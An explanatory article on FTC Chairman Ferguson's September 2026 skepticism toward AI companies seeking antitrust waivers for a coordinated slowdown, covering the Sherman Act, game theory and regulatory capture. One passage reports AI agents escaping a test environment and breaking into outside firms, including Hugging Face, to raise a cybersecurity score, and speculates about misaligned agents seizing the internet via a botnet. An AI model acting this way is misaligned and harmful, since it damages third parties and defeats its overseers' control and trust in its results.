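# FTC Chairman Ferguson's warning about AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions

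## What Ferguson said and the antitrust law behind it

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce US antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses. On September 15, 2026, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulations while asking for an antitrust exemption. An antitrust exemption is a rule, normally an act of Congress, that stops antitrust law from applying to specified conduct by competitors.

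Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had made the best-known request of that kind three days earlier. Anthropic is a frontier AI company, meaning it develops the most capable general AI models. Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown, in which frontier companies would improve their models more slowly for the sake of safety, either by agreement or under a common policy. Competitors that agree to hold back their products risk breaking one of the oldest rules of US antitrust law, so he also asked for what he called a waiver, a narrow permission for some of the talks a slowdown would need. Supporters saw the waiver as removing a legal obstacle to caution, while Ferguson saw established companies seeking protection from newcomers.

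### The remarks at Georgetown

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, September 12, and Ferguson spoke the following Tuesday. On Friday, September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic and three other AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow down. Ferguson defended his agency's continuing role in antitrust enforcement the same day, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

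Jody Godoy (2026) of Reuters gives the fullest account of Ferguson's Tuesday remarks in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Speaking at a Georgetown University event in Washington, Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion and noted that President Donald Trump would set the federal government's AI policy. He did not directly name Anthropic. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies come to Washington seeking many new rules and, at the same time, protection from antitrust law. He said these companies are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", and that requesting an antitrust exemption as well should make anyone deeply suspicious.

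A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that makes it harder for a new company to challenge incumbents, the companies already established in a market. So Ferguson was counting the regulations themselves as barriers, and he was alarmed by the requests for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't say what he would think of a narrow permission for safety talks without new regulations.

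A second report, Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, says Ferguson cast doubt on the companies' sincerity. The sentences Reuters quoted don't go quite that far. The word "suspicious" suggests such doubt, but Ferguson explicitly described how the companies would benefit, and a company can benefit from a rule it sincerely believes in.

Godoy called the comments the first public indication of how the Trump administration views the request, although Ferguson described them as his personal opinion. How much they matter depends on what an FTC chairman can do and whom he answers to.

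### What the FTC does, and why the remark binds nobody

Congress created the FTC in 1914. Five commissioners, including the chairman, lead it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The president appoints them, with Senate confirmation, to staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from the same party.

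In Senate testimony on April 15, 2026, Ferguson said that the FTC is not a "general economic regulator" and that its mandate covers only consumer protection and antitrust enforcement, according to RealClearMarkets' *Andrew Ferguson Rejects Most of Khanservatism* (2026). On that view, the FTC's role includes judging whether competitors may agree on how fast AI advances, but not deciding how fast it should advance.

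The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department. The two consult before either opens an investigation to avoid duplicating work, and each has developed expertise in particular industries. The FTC lists computer technology and internet services among its own areas in a guide to the enforcers of antitrust law. The Justice Department alone handles some industries, such as airlines, railroads and telecommunications, and all criminal antitrust cases. If the FTC finds evidence of a crime, it can only refer it to the department.

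The FTC begins a case with an investigation, usually in private. It may then offer a consent order, in which the company agrees to stop the disputed practice without admitting that it broke the law. If the company refuses, the FTC can issue a formal complaint and argue it before an administrative law judge, in a proceeding much like a trial. The judge's decision can be appealed to the commissioners, then to a federal court of appeals and finally to the Supreme Court. In some circumstances the agency can instead ask a federal court for an injunction straight away. It can also conduct a wide-ranging study of an industry without a law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025).

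Ferguson's remark at a university event was none of these things. He opened no case and ordered nothing. The other commissioners, the Justice Department and the courts remained free to disagree with him, and he could change his own view if a company presented him with an actual agreement.

His opinion is better evidence of the White House's views than a chairman's opinion would have been a few years ago. Under the Supreme Court's 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, Congress could bar the president from dismissing FTC commissioners without cause. Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter anyway, and on June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6–3 in his favor and overruled the precedent. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) summarizes the court's reasoning that the FTC uses executive power, which the Constitution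 gives to the president, when it issues binding regulations, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court. The three dissenting justices argued that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice.

The president can therefore now fire commissioners at will. According to Law360, the decision left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department's antitrust enforcers are. Ferguson thus has good reason not to stray far from Trump's views, which gives some support to the Reuters reading. It also makes his opinion less durable, because he could do little to resist if Trump came to favor an exemption.

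### What Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

The legal obstacle to a coordinated slowdown is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 federal law against agreements that restrain trade. It prohibits "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw an ordinary business partnership, but the Supreme Court decided long ago that the act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, according to the FTC's overview of the antitrust laws. Most of the law on the subject consists of court decisions about which restraints are unreasonable.

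Suppose a town has two bakeries. Each bakes 500 loaves a day and sells them at $4. The owners meet and agree to bake only 400 each. Bread runs short, and the price goes up to $5.50. Each bakery now takes in $2,200 a day instead of $2,000 and spends less on flour, while the town pays more for less bread.

The bakers have made a horizontal agreement, which is an agreement between competitors. Specifically, it is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. The bakers never discussed a price, but the FTC writes in its guide to price fixing that an agreement to restrict output is "just as illegal as direct price fixing", because a smaller supply drives up the price.

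Courts treat plain agreements of this kind as per se illegal, which means they condemn the agreement because of its type, without hearing the parties' justification. The bakers may argue that they never agreed on anything, but not that $5.50 is a reasonable price for a loaf or that cut-throat competition was ruining them both.

So a great deal can depend on whether there was an agreement. If the price of wheat doubles and each bakery cuts back on its own, nobody has broken Section 1, even though the town ends up with just as little bread. But an agreement need not be written, and a court can infer one from conduct, such as a pattern of identical behavior that no independent business reason explains. The FTC warns that a company can also get into trouble by announcing publicly that it will raise its prices if a rival does the same. The agency says competitors may draw scrutiny if they discuss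 subjects such as capacity, production quotas, and research and development plans. Frontier AI companies could hardly plan a slowdown without discussing at least their research and development plans, which helps explain why Amodei wanted permission for talks.

Antitrust law is less strict about most dealings between competitors. Many are harmless or even good for competition, as the FTC notes in its guide to dealings with competitors, which mentions trade associations, joint ventures and standard-setting organizations. Courts judge agreements outside the blatant categories under the rule of reason. They weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, and ask whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve those benefits.

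If the two bakeries adopted a common hygiene code, a court would judge it under the rule of reason and probably uphold it. If the code also banned them from selling yesterday's bread at a discount, the court would ask how the ban served hygiene. The FTC describes a similar real case, in which it challenged an organization of store planners whose mandatory code of ethics discouraged members from offering free or discounted design work. Reasonable codes that protect the public are lawful, but calling something a code of ethics doesn't make it lawful.

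An agreement among AI companies to develop more slowly for safety reasons resembles both the pact to bake less and the hygiene code. How a court classified the agreement could decide the case, because the companies could present a full defense of it only under the rule of reason.

The FTC may challenge an agreement to restrict output even if its aim is not to raise prices, as one of the agency's cases shows. Competing oil importers agreed to stop importing or selling lubricants in Puerto Rico to pressure the legislature into repealing an environmental fee. The FTC treated this as an unlawful horizontal agreement to restrict output. It alleged that the agreement was inherently likely to harm competition and that no efficiency gain for consumers offset the harm.

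A company convicted under the Sherman Act faces a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the conspirators gained or their victims lost more than $100 million, the fine can be up to twice the gain or loss. Prosecutors normally bring criminal charges only for intentional and clear violations, such as price fixing and bid rigging.

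Private plaintiffs, both businesses and individuals, bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. Those who win can recover treble damages, which are three times their proven loss. In the bakery town, customers overpay by $1.50 on each of 800 loaves, or $1,200 a day. Over 300 trading days that makes $360,000, which a court would triple to $1,080,000. In that time the two bakeries together have taken in an extra $120,000 and used less flour. A losing defendant also pays the plaintiff's attorneys' fees. According to an account carried by the legal publisher FindLaw, the prospect of treble damages is in many instances a far stronger deterrent than criminal punishment.

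### An exemption and a promise not to sue

Exempting conduct from the antitrust statutes normally takes an act of Congress. AI companies have approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, but regulators can offer only more limited help. An agency can decline to sue. It can also give a written answer to a company that describes its planned conduct, which the Justice Department calls a business review letter and the FTC calls an advisory opinion. A favorable answer gives that agency's view of the plan but does not change what the Sherman Act forbids.

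The difference matters because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and they don't need the federal government's permission. State attorneys general can bring federal antitrust suits on behalf of their residents or on behalf of the state as a buyer, and most states also have their own antitrust laws.

| Who can act | What they can seek | After both federal agencies decide not to sue | After Congress exempts the conduct |
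| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Fines, prison terms, court orders | Stays out unless it changes its mind | Has no antitrust case |
| FTC | Cease-and-desist orders, injunctions | Stays out unless it changes its mind | Has no antitrust case |
| State attorneys general | Damages and court orders under federal or state law | Can still sue | Have no federal case; can still use state law unless Congress overrides it |
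| Private plaintiffs | Treble damages, attorneys' fees, court orders | Can still sue | Have no federal case; can still use state law unless Congress overrides it |

A frontier AI company with a favorable letter from each agency would therefore still face the treble damages that worry most defendants. The letters might help its lawyers persuade a judge that the plan was reasonable, but the judge would not have to agree.

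Ferguson has no vote on an exemption. He and his fellow commissioners could give or withhold the FTC's advice on a particular plan, but on September 15 he had no such plan to consider.

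## The AI companies' case for an antitrust waiver

Amodei asked for the waiver as part of a plan to slow AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that the work of preventing harm can keep up. Companies would keep training new models, but they would take enough time to align them (that is, make them reliably act as their developers intend), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

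In 2023, calls for a pause had made little sense to him, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying their dangers. But he argued that current models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

His first reason is that AI now speeds up its own development. Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He fears that if nobody restrains this process, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic had disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code,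 according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That figure doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, which is what Amodei's argument depends on.

The other reason is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. AI agents that the company was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into at least two outside companies, one of them the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries about a more capable group of agents that is just as badly aligned. He thinks that within six to twelve months of the essay (March to September 2027), such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

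Amodei added that milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. His case for a common policy depends on the problem being widespread, because OpenAI could fix a problem that was only its own without anyone's permission.

The plan has three steps. In the first, which Amodei calls "embedded evaluators," each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators at Anthropic will have desks, badges and company laptops. They may publish their findings. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic can redact passages for reasons such as security or confidentiality,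 but the evaluators can say publicly when a redaction mattered.

This is the one step that Anthropic took alone, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other companies. It doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to slow down. The evaluators make it possible to verify a slowdown, which comes with the next step.

In that second step, frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In Parekh's summary, regulation would cover every US frontier company, so that none of them lost ground by slowing down, and the companies would also develop voluntary standards. Amodei's preferred limit is a checkpoint. If a model can break out of the sealed environments in which developers commonly test AI, for example, its developer would have to get the model certified as properly aligned before releasing it. He considers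 limits on computing power, or on the use of AI in a company's own research, easier to game. A checkpoint has no fixed date, so a company that solved the safety problem quickly wouldn't have to wait for the others.

The last step is for the United States and other democracies to seek similar arrangements with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, but that a full worldwide pause is unlikely soon.

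### What the waiver would permit

The antitrust request belongs to the second step, and Amodei put it in a footnote. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, paraphrases him as writing that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, describes it as a request for Washington either to mediate such conversations between competitors or to permit them narrowly, and explains that governments would only have to allow the talks, not take part in them.

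So the waiver would cover only conversations, and only some of them. It would be much narrower than a general exemption for AI companies and would not protect talks about subscription prices. Whether it would be enough for Amodei's purpose depends on the outcome of the conversations.

If the companies worked out a set of checkpoints and the government made it binding on every US developer, they would need only permission to talk, because each company would then slow down to comply with the law. If they instead adopted the checkpoints as a voluntary standard, they would have an agreement among competitors about how fast to develop their products, and permission to talk would not obviously protect that agreement. Amodei's plan allows for either outcome. In the main text of his essay, he concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support",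 which sounds like more than permission to meet.

US antitrust law has no general procedure called a waiver. Congress would have to pass a law for Amodei's waiver to stop private suits over the talks.

### Why each company races when both would rather slow down

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase reflects the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

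Companies A and B share a market worth $20 billion a year in profit. If they develop at the same pace, each earns $10 billion. If one races while the other slows down, customers move to the better model, and the racer earns $16 billion to the other's $4 billion. Each company that races also creates a risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. This risk costs A and B an average of $4 billion a year each, whichever of them creates it. The table shows each company's remaining profit, in billions of dollars.

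| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| A races | A 12, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 12 by racing and 10 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 10 by slowing down.

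With these numbers, a company gains from racing because it wins $6 billion of business and takes on $4 billion in added risk. Its rival bears another $4 billion of risk, which a company that considers only its own accounts will ignore. A company will race whenever the business it gains is worth more than its own share of the added risk, however much it would prefer that everyone slowed down.

The companies could escape the race by agreeing to slow down together, but the agreement could expose them to antitrust lawsuits. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of losing a suit in which customers prove a loss of $10 billion. Treble damages raise the award to $30 billion, for an expected cost of $9 billion. That cuts the value of slowing down together from $10 billion to $1 billion for each company, less than the $2 billion each gets by racing, so they don't sign. With ordinary damages, the expected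 cost would be $3 billion and they would sign. An exemption that covered the agreement would remove the $9 billion cost and make the joint slowdown worth more than racing again.

Before Amodei's essay, Nicholas Felstead had warned that antitrust law might prevent AI companies from agreeing to a pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) responded in June to an essay in which Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause.

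Legal permission alone would not hold the companies to their agreement. Once B slows down, A can still get $12 billion by secretly racing, and B knows it. They would need a way to detect cheating and a penalty of more than $2 billion for it. The embedded evaluators, whom Amodei calls the key to verifying any commitment on pace, would do the detecting.

The two bakeries that agreed to bake less bread were in the same position as the companies in the example, which is awkward for the waiver's supporters. Each bakery would have done best by baking more while the other held back, and only an agreement let them both earn more. Antitrust law deliberately leaves bakeries in that dilemma because their customers benefit from it. The case for treating AI companies differently has to rest on the harm an accident would do to everyone else, which the table leaves out. The table also leaves out customers,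 who would wait longer for better models.

### The petition of July 2026

Employees of AI companies had made the collective action argument two months before Amodei's essay. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", Axios reported. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

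The petitioners asked only for Washington's help with an international project to build tools, both technical ones and ones for governance, that would make deliberate pacing possible, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. That request left the decision to use those tools for later, and it differs from a request for an antitrust waiver. Amodei used the petition's name for his goal and added a role for private coordination between companies.

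The AI Daily Brief stresses that individuals, not companies, signed the petition. That makes the petition somewhat better evidence that people close to the technology are worried, since an engineer gains little from a barrier against new competitors, though many employees presumably own shares. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, Axios reported.

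Anthropic reads the petition more narrowly than its title might suggest. In a post reproduced by the newsletter The Code, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the very best models, not companies that are catching up.

### Where the companies differ

Constantin reported that Altman responded to the essay the same day, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, called the embedded evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would bring them in too. Elon Musk, who runs the Grok developer SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right."

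The position of Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, is less clear. Parekh counts him among those who said yes in public that Saturday, but Vanderpool, a newsletter writer who summarized the subscribers' lawsuit, reports only that Hassabis responded to the proposal. Supporting a slower pace doesn't necessarily mean supporting a waiver. In his three words, Musk didn't mention a waiver or commit SpaceXAI to anything, including evaluators. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay, according to Parekh.

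OpenAI soon took a different position from Anthropic on the waiver. On September 14, Altman said his company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, when Ferguson made his remarks, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Stan reported.

Anthropic had been cooperating with two of its main competitors for weeks when its chief executive asked for a waiver, which weakens the claim that companies can do little without one. The cooperation and the request are compatible if the companies had kept to subjects they considered safe. Competitors can often discuss testing methods or share reports of security incidents with little legal risk, but discussing how long to hold back their next models is far riskier. Lehane's confirmation, as Stan reports it, is consistent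 with either kind of discussion.

OpenAI's approach carries legal risk, though. Four days after Altman said he would not wait, the subscribers sued the companies. The subscribers may well lose, but defending the case costs the companies money. Amodei asked for protection from this sort of risk in his footnote.

### Why not slow down alone?

David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, objected within a day of the essay. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, since they are the frontier. He wrote that they should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability, the law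 that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

Part of this is right, since nothing in Section 1 stops a company from delaying its own model for its own reasons. But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way for the two companies to avoid building superintelligence would be to "agree not to build it". That raises no antitrust problem if he meant that each company should decide on its own, but if he meant that they should agree with each other, he was recommending what the companies say they need permission to do.

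The reply to Sacks is in the table. When A slows down alone, it falls from 2 to 0, B rises from 2 to 12, and half the danger remains because B is still racing. A has given up its business for only part of the safety that a joint slowdown would bring. If A was the more careful company, the technology is also left to the less careful one.

But this reply depends on the numbers. Suppose racing costs a company $7 billion a year in risk to itself instead of $4 billion. That is more than the $6 billion of business it wins, so each company does better by slowing down whatever the other does, and neither needs an agreement. Sacks's preference for product liability makes sense in these terms, because if courts reliably make developers pay for accidents, developers bear more of the cost of the danger and have more reason to be careful. Liability works less well for very large accidents, because a company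 can't pay out more than it has. Damage of the size Amodei fears could exceed what any court could collect, and a disaster that bankrupts the developer costs the developer no more if it is ten times as large. In a follow-up essay, Amodei argued for regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that liability isn't enough on its own.

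The companies' behavior gives some support to both sides. Altman said OpenAI stopped training its own models for a time after the Hugging Face incident, so a frontier company can manage at least a short pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei answers in the follow-up essay that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true some of the time.

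None of these examples shows whether a frontier company could hold back for a year or two, the length of time Amodei hopes to gain. A company loses little by pausing for a few weeks if customers have no time to leave. Customers do have time to leave over a year, so the collective action argument is much stronger for a slowdown of that length.

If it is pointless for Anthropic to slow down while OpenAI races, it may also be pointless for American companies to slow down together while Chinese companies race, and an American exemption can't bring the Chinese companies into the agreement. Amodei accepts that the lead of US companies limits how far they can slow down, and he wants to preserve it by denying China advanced chips and cracking down on the theft of models. By his account, then, a slowdown under a waiver can last only as long as that lead does.

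## Ferguson's case for suspicion

Amodei argued from what could happen if AI companies keep racing, while Ferguson argued from how companies tend to behave when they can cooperate with rivals and have helped write the rules that newcomers must follow. Ferguson spent only two sentences on this argument at Georgetown, but he had made parts of it in speeches and official statements since 2024, which fill in the steps he left out.

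### The argument step by step

Ferguson first claims that the requested regulations are barriers to entry. In *Competition in the 21st Century* (2025), a speech to competition officials in Edinburgh, he said that powerful companies spend heavily to persuade legislators and regulators to adopt rules that raise their rivals' costs or shut them out. A rule can do this even if it treats every company alike, because compliance often costs a small company as much as a large one. Suppose the town with two bakeries makes every bakery pay $100 a day for a hygiene inspector. The fee is 5% of daily revenue for the two existing bakeries, which take in $2,000 each, but 12.5% for a newcomer that takes in $800 by selling 200 loaves at $4.

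He then adds the exemption, which would let the incumbents stop competing with each other. The two bakers could lawfully agree to bake 400 loaves each instead of 500, which would raise the price from $4 to $5.50.

A higher price attracts newcomers, though. Suppose a third baker could produce 200 loaves a day for $750. If the incumbents bake 1,000 loaves, his 200 would push the price down to $2.50. He would take in only $500, so he stays out. If the incumbents cut back to 800, his 200 loaves would bring the total back to 1,000 and the price to $4. He would take in $800 and make $50 a day. If he also had to pay for the inspector, he would lose $50 a day, so he would stay out.

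| | Price of a loaf | Third bakery | Each incumbent's daily takings after any inspection fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No inspector, no pact | $4.00 | Stays out | $2,000 |
| Inspector only | $4.00 | Stays out | $1,900 |
| Pact only | $4.00 | Opens | $1,600 |
| Inspector and pact | $5.50 | Stays out | $2,100 |

With these numbers, the incumbents lose money from the inspector alone and from the pact alone, and gain only if they get both. A baker who asks only for the inspector volunteers to pay $100 a day, so he probably cares about hygiene. If he also asks for permission to agree on output with his rival, the town has much less reason to believe that he does. This is the best reason for Ferguson to object most to the combination.

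The result depends on the numbers chosen. If it is already very hard for newcomers to enter the market, the pact is profitable even without an inspector. Building a frontier AI model is much harder than opening a bakery, so an exemption for a slowdown could harm customers even if Congress passed no new regulations.

The argument fits a broad exemption better than it fits Amodei's waiver, which would cover only certain safety conversations. But Ferguson had addressed narrow exemptions in a 2024 speech about environmental agreements, which he quoted in his *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) on a case about truck makers. He feared that competitors allowed to discuss the environment would collude about other things, and he cited Adam Smith's warning that people of the same trade seldom meet without conspiring against the public. He added that an exemption for one subject makes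 the ban on collusion about others harder to enforce. If investigators learn today that two rivals' executives meet every week, they have a reason to look closer, but under an exemption the executives could say they were discussing safety.

### Stigler's theory of regulatory capture

Godoy linked the Georgetown remarks to a perception that large technology companies use AI regulation to hinder rivals. This would be a case of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. Ferguson told the officials in Edinburgh that capture "is real" and that he had seen it while he was the most senior Republican lawyer in the Senate. He cited the economist George Stigler there and in a speech in Seoul that September, published as *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

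In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler treated regulation as something an industry obtains from politicians in exchange for votes and money. A government can pay subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitutes and fix prices. The industry tends to get its way because each company has a lot to gain, while each customer loses too little to organize against it. As one test, Stigler looked at the weight limits US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers relied more on trucks and tighter where railroads had more to lose from competition with trucks.

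Stigler also observed that an industry that already controls entry will often want to control prices as well. This closely matches Ferguson's worry that AI companies would control both entry and the pace of development. Stigler's theory also explains why a company might ask for regulation, which would be odd if regulation were only a burden.

Other parts of the theory fit this case badly. Stigler assumes that the companies in an industry want much the same thing, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, spoke against slowing down. Stigler also assumes that politicians are willing to sell favorable rules, but several of the most relevant politicians refused Amodei's request within days. And the theory works best for rules that few people notice, such as the weight limit for a truck, while Amodei made his request in an essay that was reported around the country. Capture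 could still happen later, when an agency settles the details of a certification test and only the companies' lawyers are paying attention.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Another economist, Bruce Yandle, was executive director of the FTC when he published the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. Yandle argued that a regulation is most likely to last when some groups support it for moral reasons and others for commercial ones.

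In the AI version, researchers who fear a disaster are the Baptists, and companies that want fewer rivals are the bootleggers. Unlike Stigler's theory, the story explains how a self-serving rule can have many sincere supporters. Even if the employees who signed the July petition are sincere, their employers can still benefit.

But Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists are different people. Amodei makes the moral case himself and also runs a company that might profit from the result, so knowing who is speaking doesn't show whether he is acting as a Baptist or a bootlegger. It is also less clear than it looks who would profit. Bootleggers profit from a Sunday ban because they keep selling while legal liquor stores must close. If a slowdown restrained only the most advanced developers, the companies just behind them, including Chinese ones, would keep selling, and Anthropic would be closer to the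 legal liquor store.

Parts of a rule that serve the bootleggers and do nothing for the Baptists are better grounds for suspicion than guesses about motives. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, federal rules required new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from smoke, even if the plants burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists got cleaner air, and high-sulfur coal mines in the eastern United States kept customers who might otherwise have switched to cleaner coal from the West. A limit on emissions could have cleaned the air without dictating the method, so the scrubber requirement is the suspicious part. An AI rule that let incumbents choose who certifies their rivals' models would deserve similar suspicion.

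### When a sincere company makes the same request

A company could have made the same requests as Amodei, and given the same reasons, whether it wanted only safety or only fewer rivals.

A request for an antitrust exemption is weak evidence about a company's motive. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to care mainly about safety or mainly about its market position. If 90% of self-interested companies and 60% of sincere ones would make the request, then hearing it raises the probability of self-interest from 50% to 60%. That is enough to justify reading the proposal carefully, but it doesn't refute the proposal, because even a purely selfish company may ask for a good rule. For example, buildings need fire doors even though the companies that make them profit from fire codes.

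In Seoul, Ferguson said that the rules companies propose look sensible on the surface, but that in reality "self-interest rules the day". This comes close to treating a sensible proposal as evidence of capture. If foolish proposals also count as evidence, no company could clear itself of suspicion by what it proposes. He did soften the claim by saying that companies "oftentimes", not always, craft rules to protect monopolies.

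The premise about barriers is also questionable. Anthropic's preferred slowdown would spare companies that are catching up. If the town charged for inspection only when a bakery sold more than 300 loaves a day, the third baker would pay nothing, open his shop and bring the price back to $4. The two incumbents would still pay the fee and end up with $1,500 a day each, worse than any result in the table. A rule that binds only the leaders can therefore undo the combination that worries Ferguson.

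But a baker who wants to sell more than 300 loaves has to start paying just as he becomes a serious rival. A threshold in an AI law could likewise let newcomers in but make it harder for them to overtake the leaders. How much harder would depend on where Congress put the threshold and how much certification cost.

Ferguson's argument also leaves out the danger that is the main subject of Amodei's argument, though it explains well what the public might lose. The public might reasonably accept less competition for a while if a group of badly aligned AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within a year, but if that danger is remote, the public would be giving up competition for nothing.

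His earlier speeches in Edinburgh and Seoul suggest why. In both, he urged officials not to regulate AI on the assumption that the worst will happen. He prefers to wait until a company's conduct causes concrete harm, then gather evidence and act against that company. In Edinburgh he borrowed a comparison from Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, who called this approach a scalpel and regulation a sledgehammer. The approach works for the two bakers, because the town can recover the overcharge afterwards, but it is poorly suited to a catastrophe. Ferguson acknowledged that enforcement after the fact won't catch every problem, but he was talking about competition problems.

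### Ferguson's record on AI

Ferguson has held the core of his view since at least September 2024, when he was a Republican commissioner in the FTC's minority. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) on a report about social media, he wrote that a "knee-jerk regulatory response" to AI would further entrench the big technology companies. He accepted that comprehensive federal legislation might eventually be appropriate, but thought it foolish to regulate a technology that neither its creators nor its would-be regulators really understood.

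In the same statement, Ferguson attacked AI safety teams as "little more than rebranded versions" of diversity bureaucracies and blamed them for historically absurd pictures from Google's Gemini model, such as Nazi soldiers of color. His distrust of what companies do in the name of AI safety therefore predates Amodei's request by two years, and it began with concern about political bias rather than about agents that escape their test environments.

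On January 17, 2025, three days before Ferguson became chairman, the FTC released a staff report on the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic and of Microsoft with OpenAI. He voted to publish it, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he objected to a section on how the partnerships might affect competition. The study had taken less than a year and covered only five companies, and staff had said that analyzing competitive effects was beyond its scope. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

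By that standard, the Georgetown remarks were speculative too, since Ferguson was judging how rules would affect competition before anyone had written them into a specific plan. But he phrased his remarks conditionally, as a reaction to companies that ask for both things.

Ferguson also wrote in the dissent that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies. He wanted the FTC to make sure that those incumbents did not control the innovators, Anthropic and OpenAI. Twenty months later, he spoke of AI companies that want to "insulate their incumbency". He could be right both times, because Anthropic and OpenAI had grown enormously in the meantime.

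In his Senate testimony of April 15, 2026, Ferguson was wary of AI regulation but did not reject all of it. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, he told Senator Ted Cruz that comprehensive, early, European-style regulation was "a recipe for killing innovation". When Cruz asked about an unpublished Biden-era FTC proposal on AI and algorithmic pricing, Ferguson said the agency's economists had preliminarily estimated its costs at a "staggering" level. Cruz mentioned reports of more than $65 billion over ten years, but Ferguson did not confirm the figure because the analysis was confidential.

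He told another senator, Marsha Blackburn, that the FTC must not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator" and that Congress has to set the rules. He also supported a national framework to protect children, communities and creators. So he doesn't think a company becomes suspect merely by asking Congress for AI legislation.

This caution is consistent with White House policy. According to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*, the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Joe Biden to ensure that none relied on theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

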